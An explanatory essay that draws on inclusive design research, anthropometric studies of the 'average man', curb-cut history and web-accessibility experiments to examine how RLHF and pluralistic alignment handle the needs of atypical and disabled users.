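# Designing for the margins as a lesson for pluralistic AI alignment

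## What inclusive design claims and how models learn from human feedback

Inclusive design starts from people who cannot use, or struggle to use, existing designs, and makes them co-designers. It grew out of work on technology for disabled people, and its practitioners have since applied it to schools, museums, transport and voting systems. They hold that a product built to suit an average person shuts out the people furthest from that average, and that a product built around those people works better for everybody else.

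Developers of AI language models face a version of the same problem. They train these models partly on human raters' judgments, and raters disagree. Some want a short answer and some a long one, and some cannot use an answer that others find clear. Research on pluralistic alignment tries to make AI systems reflect many people's differing values instead of merging them into one standard. Inclusive designers have worked for about thirty years with people whom a single standard serves badly, so their claims, if true, are relevant to that research.

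### Disability as a mismatch

The Inclusive Design Guide's *Disability as Mismatch* describes disability as a mismatch between what a person needs and what a design offers, whereas the medical model treats it as a permanent, limiting trait of the person. A tall building without an elevator does not meet the needs of a wheelchair user, or of someone exhausted after a long day. An app that works only by drag and drop fails a person with a broken wrist and a person who uses a screen reader, which is software that reads the screen aloud and that blind people usually operate from the keyboard. Adding a second way to move items would remove the mismatch without either person having to change.

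On this view the designer is responsible for the problem, which comes and goes with circumstances such as a dark room or a small phone. An atypical user is a person whose needs differ greatly from those of most users on at least one dimension that matters to the system. An access need is something such a user requires to use the system at all, not just something they would like. If one reader finds pale grey text ugly and another cannot read it, only the second has an access need.

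Universal design was an earlier answer to mismatch. It began in architecture and industrial design, and it aims for a single solution for all because a building often has one main entrance that has to serve everyone. Software does not have this constraint. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *What is inclusive design?* explains that a digital system can give each person a differently configured entrance, or one person several for different occasions. ICoD, an international design body, reports that Jutta Treviranus, who founded the centre in Canada in 1993, described universal design as "one-size-fits-all" and inclusive design as "one-size-fits-one".

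The centre also complains that universal design has come to rely on a narrow set of disability categories, which the people who coined the term did not intend. A blind person, for example, may not read Braille and may have enough sight left to navigate by the pictures. A designer who categorises that person as blind and supplies Braille has created a new mismatch.

### Treviranus's three dimensions

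One of the three dimensions of Treviranus's framework is to design for human variability. In the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design, Part One*, she argues that no average person exists, citing Todd Rose's book *The End of Average*, whose best-known case is a study of pilots' body sizes. She adds that disabled people differ from one another more than users of standard designs do, and have less room to adapt when a design fits badly. She sets three conditions on personalization. First, the personal version must not be a separate product, because separate products cost more and soon stop working with everything else. Second, if software learns what a person needs, that person should direct the learning and gain the insight. Third, the best fit is the one that suits the goal, which may not be the most comfortable one. For example, a student needs some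 difficulty, and a news reader needs to encounter unfamiliar views.

Another dimension is co-design, which holds that people who cannot use the current design should join the team as full members from the start, and that the team should ask at each round who is still missing. In *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design*, Treviranus bases this on a pattern that distressed her over a long career. She saw that the harder designers worked at respected methods such as focus groups and observation behind one-way mirrors, the more they tended to miss what atypical users needed.

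The remaining dimension is attention to the wider system. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design, Part Three* describes a school that had made its standardized exams "fully accessible", meeting every criterion of the official web accessibility guidelines. The student who demonstrated one of the exams could make only one voluntary movement, which he used to press a switch. With that switch he had to steer a cursor around an on-screen keyboard. Each question took up to 30 selections, and each selection took several presses. Operating the exam required more thought than knowing the answers. The school had followed the guidelines without considering how the exam, the keyboard and the student worked together.

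### Two claims, which can come apart

The framework holds two claims that its advocates usually make in one breath.

One claim of inclusive design is that averages leave out outliers. Treviranus writes that the larger the data set and the more powerful the statistics, the more likely rare needs are to disappear, because the data pull the design toward the mean. This pull is plausible, but the size of the data set is probably not the cause. A larger survey includes more screen-reader users, so an analyst who looks at them separately will learn more about them. Their needs disappear when someone pools all the answers and picks one design for everybody.

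The other claim is that starting from outliers serves everyone better. Treviranus writes, "If you reach the edge, the design will also work better for the center." She reasons that people who cannot use a design have no stake in defending it, and that a design that accommodates them gives other users more options when their circumstances change. She adds that a city that protects the data of the residents most exposed to misuse will probably have protected everyone else too. She also reports that co-designed products need fewer service calls and less training, and last longer, but she gives no measurements, and the projects are her own centre's. She concedes that designers must work to keep a product usable and coherent while they add options, which suggests that the gain for the majority is not automatic.

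Averages could exclude people even if the remedy helped no one else. Disabled users would still have a claim to the remedy, but it would rest on fairness rather than on the curb-cut effect, the benefit that people without a disability get from a feature made for disabled people. A company persuaded only by the promise of wider benefit would have no reason to build a feature that helps one user in a thousand and nobody else. So evidence that averages exclude people should not count as evidence that the remedy has wider benefits, or the reverse.

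### How a model learns from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce responses that human raters prefer. Developers use it because most people can recognize the better of two responses, even though nobody can write down everything that makes a response good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence, which a single request can illustrate.

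Suppose someone asks, "How do I attach a file to this email?" Developers start with a model that has already learned from a great deal of text and from examples of good responses, and have it generate two responses. One tells the user to click the paperclip icon at the bottom of the window. The other tells the user to press the Tab key until reaching the "Attach files" button, then press Enter. A sighted person with a mouse will find the paperclip response quicker. A blind person with a screen reader can't see where the paperclip is and probably has no use for a mouse, so only the keyboard response works for them.

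A rater reads both responses and picks the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison. The people whose judgments developers use this way are the rater pool. The data include the request, the winner and the loser, but not preference intensity, meaning how much better one response is for a person than the other. If a sighted rater finds the keyboard response slightly fussy and a blind rater cannot follow the other response at all, their choices count equally and cancel out.

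Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on many of these choices. It takes a request and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two responses' scores predicts how often a randomly drawn rater would pick one over the other. If 49 raters in 50 are sighted people with a mouse (an invented figure), the paperclip response will probably score far higher. It will get the same score for everyone who types that request, because the reward model receives only the request and the response.

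In the last step, developers train the original model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the original. When developers loosen that penalty, even a small difference in score can greatly change the model's behavior, and Halpern and colleagues warn that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow at this stage. In the example, the finished model mentions the paperclip nearly every time. Real models are less crude, and a current one may well offer both routes without being asked.

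Standard RLHF treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one right answer. This does little harm where people mostly agree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) objects that it fits the model to an "average" preference and discards informative variation. "Average" is imprecise, since the actual rule is closer to an old voting method, but Treviranus makes recognizably the same complaint about the same mechanism, in which many people's answers are pooled to produce one winner. The scores must also hold for responses, requests and people that were never in the data, and an atypical user is likely to be one of those people.

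### What else shapes a model in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training data. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document that describes the values and behavior the company wants. Anthropic uses it at various stages of training. Claude itself uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, a task that human raters do in RLHF. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a research example in which researchers give a model the full constitution, a prompt and several candidate responses, and ask it to explain in two or three sentences which response is best by the constitution's principles. In a separate exercise, a model grades responses against a list of specific items, and the researchers can openly adjust the weight of each item.

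Some training involves no comparison of responses. In experiments described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic trained a model on AI-written documents, including fictional stories and accounts of who Claude is, and then on a small set of chat transcripts. But people still take part in training. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers but does not say how much of the training depends on these workers.

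OpenAI also works toward a written target, its Model Spec, which it reorganized around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), no single method teaches all the behavior in the Spec, and no training process can cover the long tail of unusual situations that appear in real use. Atypical users' requests will often fall in that tail.

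RLHF is only one part of how a 2026 model is trained, and its share is undisclosed, so findings about it describe only part of that training. Findings about the rater pool apply wherever companies still collect human choices. They apply less directly where an AI judge ranks responses by a written document, because no majority of raters can outvote a minority there. But people wrote the document. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution itself combines many principles and that someone must use discretion when they conflict, so the document raises the same problem of whose views prevail. A principle such as "be helpful" also doesn't settle whether the paperclip or the keyboard makes the better answer. An AI judge that has learned mostly from sighted people's writing might well choose as they would, though this is conjecture.

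### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic. They were thinking mainly of values and opinions. An access need is neither, so applying their definitions to the email request stretches them somewhat.

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. When asked about the attachment, such a model gives both methods in one response. The sighted reader skips a sentence, and the screen-reader user has to listen past the paperclip method but still gets instructions that work. Developers have to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, as one procedure, polling people and requiring a minimum level of support, but a method that one person in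 several hundred needs could easily fall below that minimum. RLHF does not rule out Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to train a single small model to give a range of perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a set of community-specific models and another model to merge their output.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it. If 2 percent of that population would explain the keyboard method, the model explains it 2 percent of the time, regardless of who asks. A screen-reader user therefore gets the paperclip answer 49 times out of 50, and a sighted reader occasionally gets a confusing explanation of the Tab key. This makes the approach nearly useless for access needs. It is better suited to its intended purposes, such as simulating how a population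 would answer a survey. Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at such simulation.

A *steerably pluralistic* model adopts a particular perspective or attribute on request. If a user says "I use a screen reader", the model gives the keyboard method and leaves out the paperclip, while a sighted reader gets the reverse. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization to a single user as steering, which makes this form of pluralism the closest to one-size-fits-one. It also has the weakness that the centre found in disability categories. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broadly defined attribute can flatten differences among the people it describes, and a model steered to "blind user" might assume Braille or remove pictures that a person with some sight relies on. Steering by a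 person's own account of what works for them avoids some of this and respects Treviranus's condition that the person should direct the learning. But the person has to know that the model can adapt and be willing to mention a disability to it. Someone who types only the question gets the model's default behavior, which in the example is the paperclip.

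## Why a design for the average person fits few people

In 1950 the US Air Force measured more than 4,000 of its flying personnel. Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at its Aero Medical Laboratory, later searched the results for an average man and reported in *The "Average Man"?* (1952) that there wasn't one.

### Ten measurements

Daniels chose ten measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as approximately average on one of them if he fell within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) Mean height was 175.5 cm with a standard deviation of 6.2 cm, so after rounding, any man between roughly 174 and 178 cm counted as average in height. These bands were generous, including 24 to 31 percent of the men on nine of the measurements and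 42 percent on neck size, where rounding to whole centimeters widened the band most.

He then went through the measurements in order, keeping only the men who had been average on every one so far.

| Measurement added | Men in the average band, of 4,063 | Men average on everything so far | Prediction if measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
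| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

The last column follows from Daniels's figures, though it is not in his note. About 26.0 percent of the men were average in height and 25.2 percent in chest circumference. If the two measurements were unrelated, 4,063 × 0.260 × 0.252, or about 266 men, would be average on both. Extending the multiplication to all ten measurements gives an expected number of about 0.01 men.

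In real bodies, the measurements are correlated. A man of average height tends to have arms of average length, which is why two men remained after nine steps when the multiplication predicts 0.05. If the measurements had been perfectly correlated, nearly a quarter of the men would have passed all ten steps. The actual correlations slowed the elimination but were much too weak to stop it.

Daniels also examined one of the last two men. Of 100 measurements, 62 fell within the middle 40 percent of the population, 29 fell below it and 9 above. A man picked at random would have about 40 in that range, so this man was closer to average than most, but 38 of his measurements were still outside it.

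Daniels showed that nobody matches the average, but a jacket cut to the mean could still fit some people. How many depends on how much misfit the jacket allows. If the ten measurements were unrelated and each followed a bell curve, a design that tolerated one standard deviation either way on all ten would fit about 90 of the 4,063 men, and one that tolerated two would fit about 2,550.

His result has held up reasonably well. *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the count on newer data, but widened the band to 0.35 standard deviations because too few people fell within 0.3. Among 2,391 civilians, one person fell within the band on nine measurements and nobody did on all ten. Among 6,068 US soldiers, three people did on all ten, and all three were men. The study pooled the sexes, so the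 mean fell between them, and no women remained after about the sixth measurement. The paper scales up the soldiers' rate, about one in 2,000, to 387 million average people worldwide, but that figure is 100 times too high because of a decimal error, and the correct one is about 3.9 million.

### The cockpit story

Many people know Daniels's work through Todd Rose's *The End of Average*, which Treviranus cites. In Rose's telling, pilots kept crashing because engineers had built cockpits around an average pilot, Daniels exposed the mistake, and the Air Force responded with adjustable seats. Pettys-Baker and colleagues repeat the claim about the crashes.

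Adjustable fighter seats predate Daniels's study. In a 1946 report listed in his bibliography, *Human Body Size in Military Aircraft and Personal Equipment*, Randall, Damon and colleagues described seats that slid up and down on tubes as common practice in fighters. They complained that the tubes sloped the wrong way, so raising the seat for a short pilot also moved him back, away from the rudder pedals.

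Wartime designers worked from several body sizes rather than a single average man. *Statistical Concepts in Design* (McConville and Churchill, 1976) describes three scale manikins, small, medium and large, with which Army Air Force anthropologists hoped to fit about 90 percent of aircrew. (Churchill had compiled the statistics for Daniels's note.) The paper attributes the worst wartime problems to a change in who was flying. For a time before the war, the Army barred fighter pilots taller than 68 inches. When it needed more men, it dropped its size limits without considering the body sizes engineers had used to design the aircraft.

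Daniels advises designing for a range of sizes. He points out that a doorway as high as the average man makes roughly half the population stoop, while one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95 percent walk through upright. He doesn't mention crashes, and he brings up cockpit layout only as another problem his method would apply to.

### A wide range still misses people

Designing for a range works well for a doorway, where only height matters, but less well when many dimensions matter at once. In *Empirical Reduction in Potential User Population*, Moroney and Smith (1972) took 13 cockpit-related measurements of 1,547 naval aviators and applied the usual limits, excluding the smallest and largest 5 percent on each. Each measurement alone excluded about 10 percent of the aviators, but together they excluded 814, or 52.6 percent. Unrelated measurements would have excluded 75 percent (1 −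 0.9¹³), so correlation reduced the number excluded here too.

Fitting the last few people requires a design to cover a much wider range of sizes. In Air Force data from 1967, McConville and Churchill found that the heights of the middle half of men spanned 8.4 cm, those of the middle 90 percent spanned 20.4 cm, and those of the whole group spanned 35.5 cm. Covering the last tenth takes another 15 cm, almost twice what the middle half needs. They concluded that designers can rarely cover more than 90 to 95 percent of people without making the product worse, which is close to the opposite of what inclusive designers believe.

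The researchers also warn against inventing an extreme user. When they divided women's height into 14 vertical segments and added up the 95th percentile of each, they got a woman 202.2 cm tall, about 19 cm taller than the tallest of the 1,905 women in the survey. A "typical disabled user" with every need on a checklist would be just as fictional.

A design can therefore fail people in two ways. It can assume a combination of traits that nobody has, so that nearly everyone fits slightly badly on some dimension and puts up with it. Or it can accept a wide range on every dimension and still exclude anyone who falls outside the range on one. Of the 814 aviators whom Moroney and Smith excluded, 355 failed on only one measurement. Replacing the average with a range helps people who fit slightly badly, but not those outside the range, and people with access needs are usually in the second group.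 Because Daniels studied only serving flyers, his count is good evidence about ordinary variation but provides little evidence about disability.

### Needs at the edge

In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, Treviranus explains that she has asked people for several decades what they need "to thrive and participate fully". She plots their answers as a cloud of points, which she calls the human starburst. About 80 percent of the points fall in the central 20 percent of the space. The rest are scattered over the remaining 80 percent, and the further they are from the center, the further they are from each other.

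Most of her argument depends on that last feature. Although one product can suit many people near the center, no single alternative will serve everyone at the edge. In an essay for the Inclusive Design Research Centre, she adds that researchers struggle to study people at the edge, because the methods they favor require a homogeneous group and a few dissimilar people rarely produce a statistically significant result.

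The heights show the same thinning toward the edge, but the 80/20 split is harder to accept. Treviranus borrows it from the economist Vilfredo Pareto and doesn't explain how she measured the "space". Her crowded center also seems to conflict with Daniels, who found no one at the center. Both can be right if people near the middle are similar enough for ordinary products to work for them despite their differences. Drawing the cloud in two or three dimensions makes these people look more alike than they are.

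Treviranus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, argues that even if training data included disabled people in proportion to their numbers, an AI system would "still side with the statistically average". Canada's voluntary national standard, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Accessibility Standards Canada, 2025), includes the same idea. It defines "statistical discrimination" as harm to people far from the average that proportional data cannot fix. Treviranus chaired the committee, so the standard gives her argument official backing but adds no evidence for it.

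She is right about any system that gives everyone the same answer, such as the model in the email example. But the standard's definition goes too far in calling statistical reasoning "inaccurate or wrong" for anyone who is not average. A formula that predicts shoe size from foot length works well even for very long feet. A system can serve unusual people if it knows what is unusual about them and has learned from enough similar cases.

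People with disabilities tend not to provide many similar cases for a model to learn from. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, contrasts disability with race and gender. When researchers found that face-analysis systems made far more errors on Black women than on white men, IBM, where Trewin worked, rebalanced its training data and cut the gap by an order of magnitude. Trewin doubts that this would work for disability, which takes too many forms and degrees and often changes over time. Developers often discard outliers as noise, and even if they keep them, there may be too few people with a given type and severity of disability for a model to find a pattern.

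Testing can also miss small groups. Trewin imagines 1,000 job applicants, of whom 50 are disabled and five use a screen reader or magnifier. The online test works badly with their software, so they answer slowly and the system rejects them. If the shortlist of 20 includes one disabled applicant, the employer has matched the 5 percent share and passes a common fairness check, even though all five screen reader and magnifier users were rejected. Trewin argues that testing every subgroup separately is impractical and that there would rarely be enough data. Random sampling helps little because small subgroups may suffer harms that it seldom detects, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) also warns. If one user in 500 has a particular need, a random sample of 1,000 users will contain two such people on average, and about one sample in seven will contain none.

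Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that the endless number of possible subgroups is a serious problem only in the abstract, because people who know the setting can say which groups matter there. An employer with an online test needs to check it only for disabilities that affect how people use a keyboard, read a screen or work within a time limit. That shortens the list a good deal, although somebody still has to know which disabilities belong on it.

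### From bodies to answers

A language model's responses also vary in length, literalness, formatting, caution and pace (how many steps the reader has to take in at a time). Suppose that 80 percent of users are content with the model's usual choice on each of these five dimensions, and that their tastes on each are independent. Then only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, are content with all five. These figures are invented, and real tastes probably overlap more, which would make the share higher. Most of the other 67 percent could work around the mismatch by skimming a long answer or ignoring a needless warning. But someone who can't follow more than three steps at a time can't use a list of twelve, even if the rest of the response suits them.

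Unlike a cockpit, a steerable model can fit its answer to each person, so in principle it doesn't need an average. But tests support the worry about steering by a label such as "blind". In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) put 500 questions to five open-weight models, with and without a disclosure such as "I am blind and use a screen reader". When asked about the Higgs boson after that disclosure, one model dropped nearly all the formal physics and wrote about an "invisible medium", even though screen readers can read properly formatted mathematics aloud.

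Across all the questions, technical content fell by an average of 0.34 on an index from 0 to 1, and by 0.53 in physics. Some of that drop is noise, because the index cannot go below zero and any two answers to the same question will differ. But reading level could have moved either way, and it also fell, by about 0.9 of a school grade. Raters who knew the subjects preferred the answers written without the disclosure. Results from an exploratory run on older commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were in the same direction. In effect, the models had switched from writing for an average user to writing for an inaccurate idea of an average disabled user. Settings that people adjust for themselves would avoid this guesswork for those who find them.

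The analogy is also weaker because preferences are less stable than body measurements. The same person may want a short answer at work and a long one when studying, and tastes change as people get used to things. Many preferences also have no mean, since there is nothing halfway between a literal answer and a figurative one.

Choosing the most popular option on each dimension can produce a response that nobody wanted. Suppose one user wants short, plain, figurative answers, another wants short, bulleted, literal ones, and a third wants long, plain, literal ones. A style guide that followed the majority on each dimension would call for short, plain, literal answers, which none of them chose. Each user loses on only one point, which is a fair compromise on matters of taste. But if the third user needs a longer answer to follow it, the short one is unusable for them.

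## Whether designing for disabled users also serves everyone else

The standard evidence that designs for disabled people help everyone is the curb cut, a short ramp between the sidewalk and the street. Cities build curb cuts for wheelchair users, but people with strollers, suitcases and delivery carts use them too. *Curb Cuts and Computers* (Petrick, 2019) describes how disability advocates in the 1980s used curb cuts as an analogy to argue for accessible personal computers. They wanted to challenge assumptions about who used computers and show that people with different abilities could operate the same machine.

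### Berkeley's curb cuts

According to *Designing Berkeley's Wheelchair Route, 1970-1974* (Williamson, 2012), the first planned wheelchair route in the United States was in Berkeley, California. In the 1960s a group of disabled students lived in Cowell Hospital, the only building on the university campus that could house wheelchair users. They drove heavy motorized chairs in the street or had friends drag them over curbs, and they lobbied for better access. The first curb cuts came about by coincidence, when the city renovated Telegraph Avenue after the 1969 riots over a plot of land called People's Park. A new building code led the city to put wide, flat ramps at the corners.

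Wheelchair users welcomed the ramps but saw problems with them. The ramps had removed the drop at the curb that blind pedestrians used to find the end of the sidewalk, and they pointed diagonally into the intersection, toward turning cars. For the next round of building, disabled residents mapped more than 100 sites and proposed a steep, sharp-edged cut set to one side of the main crossing. This design was harder for wheelchair users, who accepted it as a compromise with other pedestrians' needs. The city later added textured slabs, often with bright yellow bumps, so that blind people could detect the change in surface.

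The conflict continued in the California Council of the Blind's *Resolution 96B-8*, which objects to corners with rounded curbs or no curbs and attributes the trend mainly to people with mobility disabilities and to architects who liked the look. The resolution adds that a squared curb gives a blind person something to line up with before crossing. AARP, an American organization for older people, warns that diagonal curb cuts send people who cannot see into the middle of traffic.

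The best-known example of a design that helps everyone initially put another group of disabled people at risk. It improved because people with different disabilities worked on the second version. This is better evidence for co-design than for the idea that a design made for one marginalized group will suit everyone else.

The popular story also leaves out how hard people had to push. In *Feminist Cyberlaw*, the legal scholar Blake Reid describes how Berkeley students called the Rolling Quads went out at night with their attendants and mixed their own concrete to build ramps. *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People* (Zong and Elavsky, 2026) adds that police threatened activists with arrest. The blogger crystaljjlee credits the historian Aimi Hamraie with a version in which activists took sledgehammers to the sidewalks. Williamson, who writes mainly about the city's building program,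 doesn't mention night work. The accounts differ on the tools, but in all of them the city needed prompting to consider the wheelchair route.

*Building Access* (Hamraie, 2017) objects to treating accessible design as common sense that everyone now shares. In 1990 protesters left their wheelchairs and crutches at the foot of the US Capitol and crawled up the steps to demand the Americans with Disabilities Act, which made access to buildings, transport and workplaces a civil right. For the law's 25th anniversary, Google's charitable arm commissioned a mural in Washington quoting the first President Bush on disabled people passing through "once-closed doors", but the artists painted it on a staircase, a barrier to wheelchair users. When designers say a thing is for everyone, Hamraie asks who counts as everyone and how the designers know, a question that applies to Telegraph Avenue's first ramps,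 whose designers had evidently not considered blind pedestrians.

### Experiments with accessible websites

Websites are a better test than a single street of how often access features help people without disabilities, because researchers can build several versions of the same site and randomly assign people to them. Most of the experiments use the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a list of 61 criteria such as sufficient contrast between text and background. A site that meets the basic criteria is graded A, and one that meets more of them is graded AA.

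*Disability-Friendly Website Design* (Schmutz, 2017) reports three experiments with the website of a small town in Liechtenstein. The original site had an AA accessibility certificate. Schmutz and his co-workers kept one copy unchanged and made others less accessible, so that they met only level A or failed to meet even that. Each participant then used one version for tasks such as finding the bus to the sports center or ordering firewood.

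The first experiment, published in 2016, had 61 participants without disabilities, nearly all of them students. Those who used the AA site completed more tasks, worked faster, and rated the site as more usable and less effortful than those who used the failing site. The A site showed no detectable improvement over the failing one. The second experiment, Schmutz, Sonderegger and Sauer's *Implementing Recommendations From Web Accessibility Guidelines*, included 55 people with visual impairments, most of them blind, and 55 people without. The third, *Effects of accessible website design on nondisabled users* (2017), compared younger and older adults on laptops and small tablets. The table gives the averages for the failing site, then the AA site.

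| Experiment | Participants | Tasks completed | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61 nondisabled, mostly students | 65% → 82% | 137 → 117 |
| Second | 55 visually impaired | 58% → 75% | 260 → 199 |
| Second | 55 without visual impairments | 84% → 89% | 120 → 95 |
| Third | 110 nondisabled, aged 19 to 82 | 82% → 89% | 106 → 93 |

The effect has the same direction in every row. Cohen's d, a common measure for comparing such results, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For tasks completed, Schmutz reports a d of 1.22 in the first experiment, 0.62 in the second (both groups together) and 0.39 in the third.

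In the second experiment, Schmutz and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' gains and concluded that the guidelines may help both alike. But the visually impaired participants gained 17 percentage points in tasks completed, while the sighted participants gained fewer than 6. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the true difference between 5 points in favor of the sighted group and 29 points in favor of the visually impaired group. It puts the sighted group's own change between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 17. The experiment was too small to show that the groups benefited equally, or even that the sighted group benefited on this measure. Schmutz acknowledges that the sample was small for comparing the groups' gains.

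The evidence for nondisabled people therefore comes mostly from the other two experiments, and in the third experiment the time savings depended on the device. Tablet users took 95 seconds per task on the AA site, compared with 125 on the failing site. Laptop users completed slightly more tasks on the AA site but were no faster, and older laptop users were slower, averaging 120 seconds compared with 101 on the failing site.

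A later experiment, however, found that accessibility had no statistically significant effect on usability or user experience. In *How compliance with web accessibility standards shapes the experiences of users*, Vollenwyder, Petralito and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of an online shop, one that failed the accessibility standard and one that met it at level AA, with 66 visually impaired people and 65 others. In free-text answers, visually impaired participants reported more good experiences with the accessible shop, and the others reported fewer bad experiences with it.

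### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may be chance. If Vollenwyder and colleagues split their participants evenly, about 65 people used each version of the shop. In a study of that size, an effect as large as the 0.39 in Schmutz's third experiment would fail to reach significance about two times in five. Vollenwyder and colleagues also found no significant gain for the visually impaired participants, whom the guidelines are meant to help. Because the study didn't detect the effect in the group where it should be largest, it is weak evidence about whether other users benefit.

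The tasks differed too. Most people have bought things online many times and know where to find the basket, and Vollenwyder and colleagues note that most of their participants were experienced users. Few people have ordered firewood from a town council, and clear headings and links probably matter more when a person doesn't know where to look.

Less room for improvement may also explain why Schmutz's own effects shrank. Schmutz suspected the participants' age, but the data did not settle whether that was the cause. A simpler possible explanation is the time limit, which was four minutes per task in the first experiment, six in the second and five in the third. People are more likely to fail a task because of a confusing page when they have less time. In the later experiments, nondisabled participants completed over 80 percent of their tasks even on the failing site.

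The largest question is what the researchers changed. They turned black text grey, removed some section headings, and replaced people's e-mail addresses with the word "link", which would make a page harder for anyone to use. Schmutz notes that these accessibility criteria overlap heavily with general advice on good web design. Other changes could affect only some users. In the later experiments, the failing site described every picture as "image", which only screen-reader users would notice. It also cut off enlarged text, but none of the nondisabled participants in the first experiment had enlarged any.

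The experiments thus tested several features together, and nondisabled people benefited from the ones that are also ordinary good design. This finding is useful because many web designers, according to Schmutz, believe accessible sites are ugly and worse for most people. It does not show that every access feature has wider benefits. In an older comparison that Schmutz describes, the researchers Petrie and Kheir had six blind and six sighted people use the same two websites and report their problems. Only about 15 percent of the problems were reported by both groups.

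### Easy-to-read text

The fourth experiment in Schmutz's thesis comes closest to what a language model does, because it changed only the words. Participants in the earlier experiments had complained that the websites' language gave them more trouble than the layout. So Schmutz and his co-workers rewrote a leisure center's website in easy-to-read language, a simplified style meant mainly for people with cognitive disabilities, and tested it on 128 nondisabled people.

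Readers of the easy version recognized more of its content afterward (d = 0.44) and did better on true-or-false questions about it (0.51). They also liked the text much less (−0.86) and were less inclined to revisit the site (−0.58). They took longer to read it (1.24), presumably because the easy version was longer, as their reading speed did not differ significantly.

This result points to a problem with training on human choices. In a pairwise comparison, nondisabled raters who choose the version they like more will tend to reject the easy one, even when they understood it better. A developer who collected only those choices would conclude that plain text is bad. The raters would be reporting their taste accurately, but the model would get worse for people who need the plain version and, judging by the comprehension tests, somewhat worse at informing the raters. This is an inference, since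 the experiment did not involve a language model or pairwise choices, but it suggests that developers looking for side benefits should test what people can do with a response as well as which response they prefer.

### Who gains and who pays

Access features affect people who don't need them in different ways, and the curb cut illustrates only the best case, where those people benefit too. Similarly, a chatbot that puts its answer in the first sentence spares screen-reader users a preamble and saves hurried readers time.

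Other features, such as braille on a door sign, help the people who use them and don't affect anyone else. The picture descriptions on Schmutz's town website are another example, as would be a label on a chatbot's "copy" button that only a screen reader announces. Someone has to write the text, but such features are easy to add in software because an interface can hold information that reaches only those who need it.

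Reserved parking does make other people walk further, because there are only so many spaces near the entrance. AI developers also have to divide limited resources. If a company pays for 10,000 pairwise comparisons and reserves 500 of them for raters who use screen readers, it collects 500 fewer from other people. If a voice assistant waits longer before it answers, so as not to interrupt a person who stutters, everyone waits slightly longer. Such a trade can be well worth making when some people lose a second and others gain the use of the product. But some people are still worse off, and a developer who promises that everyone will benefit is misleading them.

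In the hardest cases, two access needs conflict. crystaljjlee imagines a meeting room that has to hold one person with a severe allergy to pet hair and another with a service dog. Berkeley's first ramps created a similar conflict between wheelchair users and blind pedestrians. Suppose an AI product writes a summary of each meeting for a whole team. One member has trouble with dense text and uses the emoji at the start of each item to find her place, but her blind colleague's screen reader reads out the name of every emoji before the words.

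A chatbot can often avoid such conflicts by adapting its answer to each user. The conflicts recur when several people share one output, as the team does, and in the chatbot's default behavior.

Only some features designed for disabled users therefore work better for everyone else, and nobody seems to have counted how many do. Advocates naturally collect successes such as curb cuts, so the proportion cannot be estimated from a list of famous examples.

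### Justifying access by its side benefits

Public bodies have often defended access rules by pointing to how they also benefit other people, and Reid gives several American cases. The Department of Justice argued that time saved by nondisabled people should count among the benefits of its disability regulations, even though it had not designed the regulations for them. Congress noted in the Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990 that captions can help children learn to read and immigrants learn English. Before the Telecommunications Act of 1996, an advocate from the American Council of the Blind urged lawmakers to build "electronic curb cuts" into the information highway.

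Reid thinks this habit is dangerous, partly because it offers no defense for accommodations that help only disabled people. A curb cut would always take priority over a braille sign, however badly someone needed the sign, because the curb cut also helps other people.

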